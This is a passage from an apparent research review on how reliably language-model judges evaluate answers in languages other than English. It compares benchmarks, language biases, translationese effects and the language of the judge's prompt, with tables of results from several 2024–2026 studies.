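Larger tests mostly reuse existing labels instead of collecting new ratings. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Translate to put RewardBench, an English collection of questions that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer, into 23 languages. The team had people check the translations and removed items that were badly translated or contained ideas that make sense only in English. Each language has about 2,870 pairs. These keep their English labels, and nobody wrote new questions for speakers of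 languages such as Hindi or Persian. A small extra part, for German and Chinese only, uses translations that people had scored.

Gureja and colleagues tested 25 models, including prompted judges and reward models. On average, the prompted judges scored 3 percent lower in other languages than in English, and the reward models scored more than 8 percent lower. The table shows five of the ten best models. The last four columns give the change from English, in percentage points, averaged over the 23 languages.

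| Model | Lowest and highest accuracy by language | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (prompted) | 81.9% Persian, 85.2% French | −1.6 | −3.6 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 79.2% Korean, 82.9% French | −2.8 | −6.0 | −4.2 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (prompted) | 73.2% Korean, 77.6% French | −1.8 | −11.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (reward model) | 64.0% Hebrew, 79.8% Spanish | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
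| Tülu 2 13B DPO (chat model used as a reward model) | 57.5% Persian, 73.6% German | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

Across the ten best models, accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points in each of the two chat categories and in safety, but only about 2 in reasoning. Reasoning problems have checkable answers, and much of a solution in mathematics or code looks the same in every language. The prompted judges handled ordinary chat well, and most of their loss came on the hard pairs. The two reward models in the table lost about 20 points on ordinary chat.

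The gap for prompted judges is small enough that errors in the labels matter. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked a sample of the pairs and at first agreed with the English label in only 80 to 87 percent of cases. Most disagreements were on safety questions, where a rater had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these as rater errors and discussed them with the raters. After this and other corrections, agreement rose to between 94 and 98 percent. That still leaves 2 to 6 percent of the labels in dispute, about as much as the prompted judges lost on average.

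The choice of translator also affects accuracy. With NLLB, an older open translation model, accuracy was 1 to 3 percent lower than with Google Translate. Some of the loss with Google Translate may also come from the translation.

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) responds to these weaknesses by building its pairs around problems that arise only in multilingual use, such as answers that mix languages or depend on features peculiar to one language. It uses translation only in a controlled way. Its five main parts cover 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician, and a sixth part on language consistency covers 122. *MM-Eval* is closer than *M-RewardBench* to what users of those languages encounter, but its items are not all translations of one another, so a lower score in one language may partly reflect harder questions in that language. *M-RewardBench*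 is therefore better for comparing languages.

*MM-Eval* also examines the scores judges give, not only which answer they prefer. The 12 judges and reward models tested did clearly worse outside English, and Son and colleagues describe their scores in lower-resource languages as unfair and inconsistent. To check whether the benchmark predicts practical usefulness, they also had judges pick the best of several answers from a model. Results on *MM-Eval* predicted success at this task better than results on other benchmarks did.

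### Does the loss follow the amount of data?

In *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested ten judges on the same 500 items in seven languages. Each item has the same gold score in every language. They measured the correlation between each judge's scores and the gold scores, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. The table's averages for groups of languages are calculated from their results.

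| Judge | English, French, German | Bengali, Hindi, Telugu, Urdu | Telugu alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

All ten judges did worse in the group of languages that Chang and colleagues call low-resource, and nine of them did worst in Telugu. The judges that were good to begin with lost the least. Within a model family, the larger version was better in nearly every language, but Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters beat Llama 3.1 with 70 billion in all seven languages.

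Like the rank correlations described earlier, this measure can't detect scores that are uniformly too high. The gold scores are also the same in every language, so the test doesn't show whether Telugu speakers would have given the Telugu text the same scores.

Most surprisingly, including a reference answer in the prompt made most of the judges here less accurate, although Zheng and colleagues had found that a reference solution helped GPT-4 grade mathematics in English. For some judges, almost all of the loss was outside English. With a reference, Gemini 1.5 Pro's correlation stayed at about 0.78 in English but fell from 0.67 to 0.47 in Telugu. Llama 3.1 70B's rose slightly in English, to 0.74, but fell from 0.49 to 0.21 in Telugu. Someone who tuned the prompt in English would have missed this problem. One possible reason for the loss is that these judges marked down good answers that differed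 from the reference, and did so more when they understood the text less well.

Accuracy losses vary so much between judges that one judge's loss does not reliably predict another's. Yet Doğruöz and colleagues found that multilingual studies commonly use a single judge. An exception in their survey is the WMT25 multilingual instruction task, which Kocmi and colleagues ran in 2025. It used judges from seven model families, covered more than ten languages and compared the judges' verdicts with human or gold labels.

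### Damaging a good answer on purpose

A tester who has neither raters nor labels can use labelling by degradation. The tester damages a good answer in a known way and asks the judge to choose between the two versions. The original is the right choice because the tester deliberately made the other version worse.

The first study by Hada and colleagues ran an early version of this test, shuffling 10 percent of the words in each text and checking whether GPT-4 lowered its score for natural wording. For documents written from a short prompt, GPT-4 never lowered the score in Chinese or Japanese. It may have been insensitive to bad Chinese and Japanese, or, as Hada and colleagues also suggest, word order in those languages may be flexible enough that the shuffled text still read naturally.

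Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o alter titles and summaries in seven languages, for example by turning a statement into its opposite. For most judges, scores fell furthest in English, though GPT-3.5 reacted most strongly to the altered titles in Urdu. Some of the alterations, such as adding an adjective, don't obviously make a text worse.

*BabelJudge* turns the idea into a general test. It damages a good answer by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names or padding it with repeated sentences. The judge then compares the original with the damaged version, in both orders. The test so far covers one judge, a version of the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B compressed to run on a laptop. Each language has ten good answers, each damaged in five ways at two levels of severity, for a total of 100 pairs.

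The rates in the paper are enough to calculate how many pairs fell into each group, assuming the judge never declared a tie.

| Language | Right in both orders | Verdict changed with the order | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 67 | 33 | 0 | 83.5% |
| English | 63 | 37 | 0 | 81.5% |
| Arabic | 59 | 36 | 5 | 77.0% |
| Swahili | 40 | 52 | 8 | 66.0% |

Reversing the order within each pair changed the judge's verdict on more than half the Swahili pairs. The judge didn't strongly favor either position, so its verdicts on many of these pairs seem to have been random. When the verdict stayed the same, it was correct in 40 of 48 cases. Keeping only the consistent verdicts would give fairly accurate results, but for fewer than half the pairs.

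*BabelJudge* combines these results into one reliability score:

reliability = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × order consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × position bias)

Order consistency is the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, and position bias is how much more often the good answer wins in one position than in the other. (A further penalty for preferring long answers applies only above a threshold that this judge never reached.) For Swahili, the formula gives:

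(0.6 × 0.660 + 0.4 × 0.480) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.080) = 0.550

The reliability score is 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili, a gap of 16.4 points. The paper reports a 23-point gap, probably because the Swahili score is 23 percent lower than the Hindi one. The paper also argues that plain accuracy understates the gap, but accuracy fell by 17.5 points, slightly more than the reliability score did.

Ten answers per language are too few to rank languages, and the answers differed between languages. The damage may also have been unequal, because deleting names relies partly on capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, and shuffling doesn't change a one-sentence answer. If some pairs were nearly identical, the judge could only guess. Even with better data, the method would mostly catch judges that miss crude damage, and a judge could pass every test but still fail to notice that an answer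 reads like a bad translation.

### Has the gap narrowed?

On tasks with a definite right answer, the best recent judges lose little accuracy outside English. In the tests described earlier, language made almost no difference to GPT-5 on general image questions or to GPT-6.1 on exam questions. Smaller recent models, including the four in Judge-LS, lost more. GPT-4 Turbo had already lost only a few points on *M-RewardBench* in 2024. The recent tests used different material from the older ones, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

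The worst results came from a different kind of task. GPT-4 failed at judging whether Bengali wording sounded natural and at scoring free text in Odia. A judge can recognize the right option in a Bengali exam question without being able to tell good Bengali prose from bad, so GPT-6.1's exam results don't show whether it would do better than GPT-4 did. Hada and colleagues published the *METAL* summaries with the native speakers' ratings, and it would cost little to find out by running a current judge on the 100 Bengali summaries.

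## Do judges favour English, or text that reads like a translation?

A judge can be less accurate outside English without preferring English, because some of its extra mistakes may favour the other language. To detect a preference, a tester has to make the judge choose between a correct answer in one language and a wrong answer in the other, then repeat the test with the languages swapped.

Suppose the question is which organ produces insulin. The judge chooses between "the pancreas" and "ini" (Swahili for "liver"). After the swap, it chooses between "kongosho" (Swahili for "pancreas") and "the liver". The table shows invented results for one judge over many such questions.

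| Language of the question | Correct answer in | Wrong answer in | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Swahili | 90% |
| English | Swahili | English | 70% |
| Swahili | English | Swahili | 80% |
| Swahili | Swahili | English | 76% |

When the question is in English, the judge is right 90 percent of the time if the correct answer is in English and 70 percent of the time if it is in Swahili. This 20-point difference measures its preference for English. The judge picks the English answer 90 percent of the time when that answer is correct and 30 percent of the time when it is wrong, an average of 60 percent. A judge without a preference would average 50 percent.

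A judge that is always right scores zero on this measure of preference, and so does one that guesses at random. An accurate judge can show only a small preference. If a judge is right 95 percent of the time on average, the largest possible gap is 10 points, between 100 and 90 percent. The measure therefore mostly reflects how a judge chooses when it is uncertain.

### Seven judges on translated exam questions

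Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, ran this test in 15 languages. (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, who compared judges' scores for the same content in 23 languages, are a different group.) The test used MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects that professionals translated from English into 14 languages. For each of 11,478 questions, the judge chose between the correct option and one wrong option. It had to reply with "1" or "2", with no explanation or ties, and its prompt included an instruction to disregard the language of the answers.

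The seven judges, released in 2024 and 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.3-70B, the multilingual Aya Expanse 32B, and two open models trained specifically as judges, Prometheus 2 and the multilingual M-Prometheus 14B.

Before mixing languages, Zhou and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy with the question and both answers in the same language. On average, the judges did best in European languages, including English, followed by Asian languages and then the two African languages, Swahili and Yoruba. Llama-3.3 and the smaller Qwen3 were close to guessing in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of text on the web doesn't fully explain the order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that similarity to English also matters.

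The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering, and largest in psychology, business and economics. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that judges struggle more with questions that depend on culture, although an economics question about marginal cost hardly depends on culture more than an engineering question about bridges. The pattern could also arise because economics questions contain more prose than mathematics questions, which gives a judge with weak Swahili more to misread.

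These accuracy figures also partly measure factual recall. A judge that can't recall which organ produces insulin will fail the question however well it applies a rubric, and a model may be able to recall a fact in English but not in Yoruba.

Zhou and colleagues concluded from this part of the study that the language of the answers usually matters more than the language of the question. This claim is unsafe to repeat because the printed formulas for the two effects are swapped. The "question effect" subtracts accuracy with an English question and translated answers from accuracy with everything in English, so only the language of the answers changes. The accompanying text describes the effect the other way round. If the calculations followed the printed formulas, the conclusion should be reversed. The formulas for the mixed-language test don't have this problem.

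### English answers, or answers that match the question?

In the mixed-language test, most judges preferred the English answer in most languages when the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still preferred English in almost every language, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the other language, and Prometheus 2's preference depended on the language.

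A judge may favour English, and may also favour answers in the same language as the question. The second preference would be sensible in ordinary use, because someone who asks in French usually wants a reply in French. Tests with English questions can't separate the two preferences, because the English answer is also in the question's language.

Comparing both kinds of question separates the two preferences, provided their effects add. In the invented table, the preference for English is 20 points when the question is in English and 4 points when it is in Swahili. The average, 12 points, is the preference for English itself. The remaining 8 points are the preference for an answer in the question's language, which raises the figure for English questions and lowers it for Swahili ones.

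Zhou and colleagues calculate the same average, which they call the "answer effect", and it is positive for most combinations of judge and language. So most of these judges leaned toward English even after the preference for answers in the question's language cancels out. The average is necessary because, with only English questions, M-Prometheus would look like another judge that favors English, although its preference usually reverses when the question changes language. GPT-5.1's results are less certain than the others because Zhou and colleagues showed it the mixed-language pairs in only one order to save money.

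A preference for English can be compatible with the finding by Zhou, Resck and colleagues that languages with less text on the web tend to get higher scores, because scoring one answer is a different task from comparing two. A judge with weak Hindi may overrate a Hindi answer when scoring it alone, but still choose an English answer over it because the judge handles English better.

If one chatbot answers Swahili users in Swahili and another answers them in English, a judge that prefers English may score the English reply higher, even though it isn't in the user's language.

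### What happens when the judge can declare a tie

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* tested the same suspicion in a different way and found no general preference for English. Its four judges compared a good English answer with a Chinese translation of that answer. Since the two mean the same, the right verdict is a tie. Each judge saw 419 pairs in both orders and so gave 838 verdicts. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

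| Judge | Tie | English preferred | Chinese preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 2.6% (22) | 15.0% (126) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 3.1% (26) | 4.3% (36) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 0.7% (6) | 3.7% (31) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 0.7% (6) | 1.8% (15) |

When one answer was better than the other, the judges declared a tie in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons, so their ties on the translated pairs evidently reflected the pairs' equivalence rather than a general tendency to declare ties.

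The remaining verdicts favored Chinese for every judge. Claude Haiku's 126 to 22 split is far too lopsided to be chance, but Gemini's 36 to 26 and DeepSeek's 15 to 6 could be. The translator, GPT-4.1 Mini, may also have tidied up clumsy sentences, which would have given the Chinese text an advantage. The paper doesn't state the language of the instruction in these comparisons. If it was Chinese, some judges may have preferred the answer that matched it.

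Both studies can be right, because a slight preference for English would show up in one test but not the other. For example, a judge might give English answers a bonus of 0.1 points and declare a tie whenever two answers are within half a point. It would call a tie between an answer and its translation, so the bonus would have no effect. But if it couldn't answer an exam question and wasn't allowed to declare a tie, it would pick English every time.

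The tasks also require different knowledge. Judging whether two texts have the same meaning requires only understanding both, but choosing between "the pancreas" and "ini" also requires some knowledge of physiology. A judge without that knowledge has to rely on other cues, and the language of the answer is one of the few available.

The difference could also come from the choice of judges and languages. No judge took part in both studies, and the tie test covers only Chinese, a language with a great deal of text available. It provides no evidence about Yoruba, where judges have more trouble reading the answers. Running the same judges on the exam questions twice, with and without the option of a tie, would show how much of the preference for English depends on forcing a choice.

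Letting a judge declare a tie is an easy precaution, but it doesn't make the judge reliable across languages. The same four judges changed more than a tenth of their verdicts when a whole comparison moved from English to Chinese.

### Is the preference only a liking for familiar text?

A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of a text. Perplexity summarizes how surprising the text was to the model overall:

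perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each piece)

If the model gave every piece of a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text. Earlier research reviewed by Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text with low perplexity, which may be why they favour their own writing. These models have seen more English than any other language, so a preference for English might be the same preference for predictable text.

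To test this, Zhou and colleagues needed the perplexity of each answer. Placing an exam option after its question would give misleading values, because the option may be worded in a way the model would never use. They therefore asked the judge the question without the options and had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in the style of the judge's reply. Then they measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. They left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following".

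They then fitted two regressions, which are formulas that predict how strongly the judge prefers one answer to the other:

preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity)

preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity) + a fixed amount for each language pair

If familiarity fully explained the preferences, the fixed amounts would be close to zero and the longer formula would predict no better than the shorter one. The comparison uses R², the share of the variation in the preferences that a formula explains.

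Perplexity alone explains little of M-Prometheus's preference between English and Chinese answers. The correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, where the minus sign means that it tended to prefer the more predictable answer, as expected. Squaring the correlation shows that perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation.

Adding the language improved the predictions most in low-resource languages such as Yoruba, and only slightly in high-resource ones such as Chinese. The effect was still visible in Chinese. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

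Zhou and colleagues also report that the contribution of language is statistically significant, but with so much data, even a very small contribution can be. With 10,000 comparisons, an increase in R² from 15.0 to 15.1 percent would be significant. The size of the increase is more informative, and it is large only for some languages.

The bigger problem is that perplexity is hard to measure well, and any error in it makes language look more important than it is. If perplexity captures only half of how unfamiliar Yoruba text is to these models, the analysis will attribute the rest to the language itself. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their figures contain noise of this kind, partly because nobody checked GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand. Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages, because models split words into more pieces in some languages than in others, and the later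 pieces of a word are often easy to guess.

The regressions rule out measured perplexity as the full explanation for the preference, but they don't rule out unfamiliarity in a broader sense. A judge that reads Yoruba poorly may avoid Yoruba answers because it can't tell whether they are right, and perplexity would measure only part of that difficulty.

### Machine translation against human writing

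A judge could also favour English indirectly, by preferring Swahili or Korean text that resembles English. Translationese is wording typical of translated text, such as the original language's word order or correct phrases that no native speaker would choose. If judges reward it, a chatbot whose answers follow English style would score higher than one that writes like a native speaker.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* that judges favour text that reads like a translation, most strongly in low-resource languages. They took reference texts written by humans and made a machine version of each by translating it into another language and back (back-translation) with NLLB, a 2022 translation model. The two versions differed in length by no more than 5 percent, and the judge compared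 them in both orders.

Their measure, bias severity, ignores verdicts that changed with the order:

bias severity = consistent verdicts for the machine text / all consistent verdicts

If a judge gives 160 consistent verdicts and 40 of them favor the machine text, severity is 0.25. The main test used 200 items in each of 30 languages, with equal numbers of high-resource languages (classes 4 and 5 of the scheme by Joshi and colleagues), mid-resource languages (class 3) and low-resource languages (classes 0 to 2). Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had very low severity in high-resource languages and much higher severity in low-resource ones.

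They also ran a harsher version in which the machine text contains a mistake, so choosing it is clearly wrong. In one Chinese example, the human answer advises eating oil in moderation to avoid too much fat, while the altered answer advises moderation to increase fat intake. The table gives average severity in this version for the untrained baseline judge, a Qwen3 model from 2025.

| Material | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource | Lowest and highest language |
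|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to open questions (Aya) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.05 English, 0.47 Yoruba |
| Reading tests (Belebele) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 Russian, 0.17 Pashto |

On news summaries, severity was 0.06 in English and 0.30 in Amharic.

Severity rises as resources fall, but it would have to exceed 0.5 to show a preference for machine translation. A judge that couldn't read Yoruba at all would have to guess, so its consistent verdicts would split evenly, giving a severity of 0.5. The Yoruba figure of 0.47 is close to that. In every language in these two sets, the judge chose the human text more often than the flawed machine text, though by a smaller margin where its command of the language was presumably weaker.

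In two of the three published examples, the flawed "machine" text is identical to the human text except for the inserted mistake and contains no translationese, so a judge that picks it has missed an error. If those examples are typical, the figures in the table mostly measure how well the judge spots errors. Other studies had already found that judges do this less well in languages with little data.

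The human text in the comparison isn't all native writing either. Zhang and colleagues count high-quality translations as human references. Belebele contains the same passages in 122 languages, so nearly all of its human text must be translated. Comparing human translation with machine translation can't show how judges treat text originally written in a language such as Yoruba.

The swap test from the exam questions would show whether a judge reads poorly or favours translationese. Half the pairs would have the mistake in the machine text and half in the human text. A judge that reads poorly would miss both kinds about equally often, while one that favours translationese would mainly miss the mistakes in the machine text.

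### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons a judge might favor translated text. Both come from training data that is mostly English and often uses translated text to fill gaps in other languages.

One explanation is closeness to English inside the model. A model represents each text as a long list of numbers at every layer. Zhang and colleagues averaged these lists over English texts to get a center for English, then measured how closely each human and machine text matched the direction of that center. In their main analysis, they report that the machine text won more often when it was the closer of the two. In the appendix, however, they describe the opposite relationship between the same measure and the machine text's win rate. Until this contradiction is resolved, this is the weaker of the two explanations.

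The other is predictability. They measured how surprising each text was to the model given an English translation of that text, then divided the machine text's figure by the human text's. A ratio below 1 means the machine text was easier to predict from the English. The ratio tended to be lower in pairs where the judge chose the machine text. This agrees with the weak link to perplexity that Zhou and colleagues found, although they measured predictability from the question, not from a translation.

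These are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't trace the bias to particular training data. When they trained a judge to disregard both signals, the bias became less severe, but the judge's accuracy on general benchmarks also improved, so it may simply have become better at spotting bad answers. Machine translation often replaces an unusual phrase with a common one. That would make the text more predictable and also easier to follow for a judge with a limited command of the language, so the judge could choose it for that reason without favouring translationese itself.

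## In which language should the judge be instructed?

A developer who wants to grade Japanese answers has three choices to make about the judge's language. The instructions tell the judge what to do, for example to read a reply to a customer and give it a score from 1 to 5. The rubric sets out what earns each score. The judge also writes some reasoning, such as a short explanation of its score, and this can be in English or Japanese whatever the language of the prompt. Researchers usually change at least two of these together, so their results rarely show which one made the difference. (Translating the answers themselves is a separate choice.)

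Suppose one line of the rubric requires a "polite tone". A word-for-word translation, *teinei na kuchō*, is correct Japanese but omits what a judge most needs to know, which is the level of politeness required. Japanese has several levels, marked largely by verb forms. *Chotto matte kudasai* ("please wait a moment") is polite enough between colleagues, but a company would normally use the more respectful *shōshō o-machi kudasai* with a customer. Both arguably have a polite tone, so a judge using the translated rubric could pass the first even though a customer might find it abrupt. A Japanese speaker writing the rubric from scratch would specify respectful forms for the customer's actions and humble forms for the company's. That line would also work in English, so a developer can fix a rubric's content without changing its language.

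### Nine prompts and four judges

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine kinds of prompt, using four open models from 2024 and 2025 as judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B.

| Prompt | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Instructions and rubric in English, without examples |
| Few-shot | The same, plus a good and a bad example with their scores |
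| Prometheus-style | A request to score and justify each criterion before the overall score |
| Chain-of-thought | A request to reason step by step before scoring |
| Role | A description of the judge as, for example, a professional English–Swahili translator |
| Self-consistency | The chain-of-thought prompt three times, with the most common score as the result |
| Cross-lingual | English instructions that name the answer's language and forbid penalizing it |
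| Monolingual | Instructions, rubric and scale in the answer's language |
| Translate-then-evaluate | A request to translate the answer into English first |

The material covers 27 languages, 18 of which Mehrabi and colleagues class as low-resource, and four tasks: translation, summaries, question answering and mathematics. The judges produced 1,068,528 valid scores from 1 to 5.

To find out what drives the scores, Mehrabi and colleagues calculated eta squared, the share of the total variation that goes with a given factor:

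eta squared = variation associated with the factor / total variation

| Factor | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.438 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Prompt | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.036 |
| Interaction of judge and prompt | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.165 | 0.247 | 0.297 |

An interaction means that the effect of a prompt depends on the judge. For example, if judge A gives an average of 4 with English instructions and 5 with Swahili ones, while judge B gives 5 and 4, then both judges and both prompts average 4.5. The interaction explains all the variation in these scores, and neither factor explains any of it on its own. In the real data, the interaction is more than four times as large as the effect of the prompt alone, so a prompt that raises one judge's scores may have no effect on another's, or may lower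 them.

The judge's share of 0.087 reflects how strict the judges are on average, not how they rank the answers. The three factors together account for only about 16 percent of the variation. Two of the 13 datasets supply about 70 percent of the items, so the figures for all tasks largely reflect those two datasets.

### What happened when the instructions changed language

The next table shows how much each judge's average score changed when Mehrabi and colleagues replaced the zero-shot prompt, which is in English, with the monolingual one.

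| Language of the answers | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Hausa | −1.56 | +1.19 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

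Gemma's gain is not good evidence for instructing it in the answer's language. Its zero-shot scores averaged only 2.29 on question answering, although the answers were correct and the usual average was above 4.5. Its scores with the other prompts, including the other English ones, were in the same range as the other judges', so almost any change of prompt would have looked like an improvement. The low zero-shot scores also inflate the interaction in the variance figures, because they occurred with only one judge and one prompt.

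Aya Expanse's average is also misleading, because the whole decline comes from Persian, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Its average change over the other 15 languages is zero. Poor prompt translations may have contributed, since Mehrabi and colleagues list only the French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian translations as checked. But a bad Yoruba prompt can't be the full explanation, because the two Qwen judges' results hardly changed with it, and Aya Expanse also lost more than a point in Persian, where the translation was checked.

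The two prompts differ in more than language. The English one calls the judge "an evaluator" and asks for a score on each criterion before the overall score. The published Catalan one calls it an expert and asks only for a single score. Wording alone can change verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. Even after allowing for how often a judge disagrees with itself on an identical prompt, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and by a practically meaningful amount on two.

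With the other English prompts, excluding translate-then-evaluate, a judge's average scores for summaries typically varied between languages by 2 to 3 percent. With the monolingual prompt, they varied by about 10 percent, a larger change than rewording the prompt in English produced. Since nearly all the summaries were human-written references, the extra variation is probably error.

Mehrabi and colleagues also checked whether judges agree on which prompts produce higher scores, and found that they disagreed almost regardless of how much data a language has. For translation, the average rank correlation between two judges was 0.46 in high-resource languages and 0.04 in low-resource ones. The decline wasn't steady, since the correlation was 0.02 for Catalan, Persian and Arabic but 0.39 for Hausa and Swahili. For summaries, the correlation was −0.30 even in high-resource languages, and for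 question answering it was close to zero everywhere.

All of these score comparisons are fragile because 12 of the 13 datasets contain only human-written reference answers. Many scores are therefore close to 5, and small differences can reorder the prompts. When three of the judges scored real model outputs instead, their averages fell, with Qwen2.5 32B's dropping from 4.42 to 3.35. The mathematics results are especially fragile because there are only eight problems per language. If all four judges changed their score on one problem from 5 to 1, that language's average would drop by half a point.

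### Agreement with people who speak the language

The remaining dataset is more informative. It contains 12,565 machine translations in 11 African languages, with human quality scores. The table gives the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human ones, and the last column averages the others.

| Prompt | Aya Expanse | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
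| Role (English) | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.402 |
| Cross-lingual (English) | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.366 |
| Monolingual | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.361 |

Gemma seems to benefit from instructions in the answer's language, and this result doesn't depend on its low zero-shot scores. Aya Expanse does much worse with such instructions, and the language of the instructions makes little difference for the two Qwen judges. On average, telling the judge in English that it is a professional translator helped more than changing the language of the prompt. These results cover only translation, and Mehrabi and colleagues had no human ratings outside English for the other tasks.

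### English rubrics for Spanish and Basque answers

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, came closer to separating the language of the rubric from the language of the material. They trained three small judges (8 billion parameters each) to grade Spanish and Basque answers. One version of the data was entirely in Spanish or Basque. The other kept the rubric and the judge's instructions in English, with only the original task and the answer in Spanish or Basque.

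The first test used 500 items with answers that GPT-4o had written to deserve a particular score. The judges matched those scores better with English rubrics, even when they had been trained with translated ones. Judges both trained and tested with English rubrics had a correlation of 0.73 with the intended scores. Zubiaga and colleagues compare this with 0.56 for judges trained on translated rubrics, but those judges apparently had to switch to English rubrics for the test, which may have lowered their accuracy. Translation errors probably do not explain the overall pattern, because the scores changed little after professional translators corrected the test items.

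For the second test, Zubiaga and colleagues machine-translated 2,000 human-scored answers from English. Correlations differed little between most of the versions, but the size of the errors varied. The table shows the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human one.

| Rubrics in training | Tested with English rubrics | Tested with translated rubrics |
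|---|---|---|
| English | 4.42 | 5.31 |
| Translated | 2.96 | 3.46 |

English rubrics gave smaller errors at test time in both rows, but judges trained on them did worse overall because they gave too many 1s and 5s. The errors are also very large. The judges in the first row did worse than a judge that gave every answer a 3, which would have a squared error of at most 4 because no score is more than two points from 3. Zubiaga and colleagues used English rubrics in all their later experiments, so their comparison is weak evidence about large judges with no special training.

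### A coding benchmark that seems to change its winner

*Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) tested how the language of the instructions affects judgments of the same work. Three coding agents, systems that write and run software on their own, had attempted 55 development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Six judges inspected the resulting files and decided whether each requirement was met. The judges' instructions and the requirements were in English, Arabic, Turkish, Chinese or Hindi, and native speakers reviewed the translations. The table shows the average share of requirements that four of the judges marked as met.

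| Language | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| Arabic | 26.2% | 51.7% | 18.4% | 14.5% |
| Turkish | 40.5% | 40.3% | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 36.7% | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Hindi | 44.0% | 53.2% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

Mahmood and colleagues report that the language of evaluation can invert model rankings. The ranked models are the judges, ordered by how many requirements they approve. GPT-4o approves the most in English and Gemini 3 Flash the most in Arabic. Gemini also leads in Hindi, but that lead is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The published averages combine the three coding agents, so they don't show whether a different agent would score highest in Arabic.

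A higher approval rate doesn't mean better judging, either, because the study has no human verdicts in the five languages and a judge that approves more may just be more lenient. On the same English material, approval ranged from 3.2 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest judge, to 44.7 percent for GPT-4o, so at least some of the judges must be badly wrong. Agreement between the judges was low, with a kappa no higher than 0.23 in any language.

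The sensitivity to language is still striking, because the code didn't change. GPT-4o approved 58.7 percent of requirements about evaluation metrics in English and 14.7 percent in Arabic. Its verdicts were fairly stable on requirements about loading data, such as loading a particular file, which leave less room for interpretation.

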